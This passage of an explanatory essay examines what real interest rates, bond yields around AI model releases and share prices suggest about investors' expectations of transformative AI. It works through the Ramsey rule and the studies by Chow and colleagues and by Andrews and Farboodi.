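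The arrival date matters almost as much. If AGI came in 2030 instead, with a 15-year lag, 35% of the gain would have appeared by 2043, rather than 10%.

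## What interest rates imply about the date

Investors who buy 30-year government bonds can lose a lot of money if they are wrong about the future, unlike people who answer a survey about 2043. In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected explosive growth or human extinction within 30 years, they should demand a much higher interest rate than they do. The paper later shared first prize in the contest on the year 2043. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

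### Why wealth or extinction would raise rates

People who expect to be ten times richer in 2036 have little reason to save for that year and good reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect everyone to be dead by then have no reason to save either. If many people hold either expectation, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, which raises the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation).

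Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption, both over the same period. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, including for the chance that they will not be alive. θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If their consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar is worth about θ% less to them.

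With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used.

### What a 10% chance does

Few investors would be certain of explosive growth. To allow for uncertainty, the calculation averages what a future dollar would be worth in each case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that consumption grows by 30% next year and a 90% chance that it grows by 2%. With the same ρ and θ, the rate on a one-year loan is given by

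1 / (1 + r) = (0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30) / 1.01

so r is 5.3%, compared with 3.0% if growth of 2% were certain.

The same 10% chance has much less effect on a 30-year loan. After 30 years of such growth, people would be about 2,600 times richer, and a repaid dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. Almost all of the loan's value to lenders would come from the other 90% of cases, so it would be worth about 10% less today. Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate.

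The interest rate depends little on whether AI turns out well, because extinction would also make the bond worthless. In Chow and colleagues' model, increasing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Their main version assumes a 15% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, growth of 30% a year once transformative AI arrives. The next table shows how much different arrival dates would add to the 30-year rate.

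| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

### What they concluded in 2023

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. A year earlier, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, which means the buyers agreed to lose about 70% of their investment's purchasing power by the early 2070s. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were strongly rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and did not seem to think it especially likely within 30 to 50 years.

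The first conclusion is much better supported. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points too high. That error is slightly larger than the effect of a 20% chance by 2043, so the level of rates could not show whether investors saw a 20% chance or none. But a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 points, enough to be visible despite the error.

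The argument also depends on evidence that real rates respond to expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following ten to 20 years, and found that higher rates preceded faster growth. Based on that pattern, the American 10-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year. But the periods overlap heavily, and the American data began only in 1999, so the data cover only about two separate decades.

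Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), used professional growth forecasts from up to 89 countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate 0.2 to 1 points higher, with an average of 0.53. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and only about 1% in several tests. The link therefore seems real but weak, and nobody has observed it at growth rates near 30%.

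Studies of individuals suggest that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

### Real yields have doubled since then

On November 23, 2026, inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over 30, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 30-year yield had risen about 1.6 percentage points since Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. If AI explained the whole rise, their table would imply about a 27% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

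AI probably explains only part of the rise in yields. The 30-year yield had already reached its highest level since 2010 in July, when Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, blamed fears of inflation and the amount of new government debt. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* attributed the rise in real yields during 2026 to government deficits, a debt of $40 trillion and private buyers who care more about price than central banks do. It also cited heavy corporate borrowing to pay for AI, which competes with government borrowing. Such borrowing can push up rates even if the data centres it pays for never make anyone richer.

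Comparing the ten-year and 30-year yields gives a clearer view of what investors expect in particular decades. Lending for 30 years at 3.19% is roughly the same as lending for ten years at 2.78% and then for another 20 at 3.4%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a rate of 3.4% between 2036 and 2056 matches growth of 2.4% a year, an ordinary rate. If investors thought explosive growth was likely in the late 2030s, the later interest rate should be far higher than the earlier one.

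### Yields fall when new models come out

Government debt and central banks constantly affect yields, so economists have looked at how yields move around news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if AI progress makes investors expect faster growth.

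Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases during which the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13. Chance is a possible but weak explanation. If releases had no effect, randomly chosen dates would produce a pattern this strong about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days on either side, and 13% over 30 days.

The standard model implies that each release made investors expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. In the second case, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the yearly chance of such an outcome fell by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. This is hard to take literally, because the yearly chance would have had to be at least 2.9% in 2022, which alone would have added 2.9 points to the real rate, and that rate was only 1.6%.

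Other explanations don't require investors to have become pessimistic. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in his model the gains go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may become poorer. This effect can be strong. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve their income, and otherwise expects 2% growth, the earlier one-year formula gives a rate of about −6.7%, which means they would pay to keep their savings somewhere safe.

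The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of what they gain, so more money goes into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields could also fall because faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default did not change much around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

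Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Maresca's explanation would fit this result if investors expect the benefits of open models to spread more widely.

The same finding has led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) shared an earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds not directly related to AI. The evidence supports that modest claim. But if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are weaker evidence that investors expect AI to arrive late.

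### Share prices measure profits

The high share prices of AI companies need not contradict the bond market, because a share price depends on one company's profits, which can soar while the economy grows at its usual rate. For example, an AI company could take $100 billion a year from advertising agencies, software firms and call centres. Its shareholders would become rich, but the country might produce only slightly more than before.

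Chow and colleagues also explain why the whole stock market is a poor guide. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone. Governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, or the company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits.

If a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy, its shares are worth, ignoring risk, next year's dividend divided by r − g. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%, and the shares are worth 33 times the dividend. If growth doubles to 4%, the interest rate rises to 9%, and the shares are worth only 20 times the dividend. With θ at 1, the interest rate rises by as much as growth, so the multiple stays the same. It is therefore unsurprising that Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change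 in the S&P 500 around model releases. They found none in Nvidia's shares either, even though the company's profits depend directly on AI.

### How much depends on θ

Economists disagree about θ, and common values run from 0.5 to 5. If growth of 30% were certain, the real rate would be 17% with a θ of 0.53, the average estimate from Chow and colleagues' regressions, and 61% with a θ of 2.

The value of θ matters much less when explosive growth is only a possibility. A 10% chance of 30 years of explosive growth adds 0.27 percentage points to the 30-year rate when θ is 0.2, the lowest estimate, and 0.35 points when θ is 1. With either value, explosive growth would make people so much richer that an extra dollar would be worth much less to them.

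A harder problem is that growth might not make extra money less valuable. If AI leads to a very expensive treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life, people may want to save for it now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that valuable new products could leave rates unchanged even if growth were explosive, although the risk of extinction would still raise them.

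They are less willing to accept that inequality would keep expected growth from raising interest rates. They reply, first, that rich investors have the most influence on rates, so rates would rise even if only a small elite expected to gain, and second, that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting most people. Maresca's model seriously challenges the first reply, because the people who get rich in it are not the ones who set the price of safe bonds. It does not test the second, since growth in the model reaches only 11%.

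### Whether investors could correct a wrong price

Most investors may not have thought about transformative AI. If so, Chow and colleagues argue, an investor who has could make a great deal of money. If long-term rates were three percentage points too low, a correction would reduce the value of American government bonds by about $1 trillion. An investor could bet against those bonds and profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, possibly years before the AI arrived.

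Critics reply that the bet is unattractive to anyone who believes in it, because unless others change their minds in time, the winnings arrive when the investor is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. An investor could spend or borrow more instead, but one person can't spend enough to move a country's interest rate. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the essay's appendix, added that no analyst gets paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

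Chow and colleagues think the first problem arises only if AI takes over so suddenly that investors get no warning. That seems to understate the problem, because a fund that bets on a distant event also has to survive years in which prices move against it. Someone who bet against 30-year inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 would have done well, since a 1.6-point rise in yield lowers their price by roughly 30%. But the bet would have made money mostly because of government debt and the central bank, and it could have failed for reasons that also had nothing to do with AI.

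Chow and colleagues also give examples of investors working out things the public didn't know. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding. In 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although their use of lithium was secret. In both cases, though, the event had already happened and some people knew the answer, whereas nobody has inside knowledge of the economy of 2043.

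Bond investors have also badly misjudged much more ordinary events. In August 2020, they bought 30-year American government bonds that paid 1.4% a year. Inflation took off within two years, and by July 2026 those bonds were worth 48 cents on the dollar, according to Richter. Investors who failed to foresee inflation that soon could also fail to foresee a change in growth 15 years away.

Even a perfectly accurate bond market might not reveal when AGI will arrive, because an investor who expects AGI in 2030 but slow adoption afterwards has almost no reason to sell a bond. The economists surveyed in 2026 gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected it to raise growth by about one percentage point. With θ at 1, an investor who agreed with them would want only about 0.14 percentage points more interest, less than yields can move in a week. In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Allyn-Feuer and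 Sanders treated interest rates as evidence of whether investors expected transformative AGI by 2043, but they assumed such AGI could easily multiply world output by ten or more.
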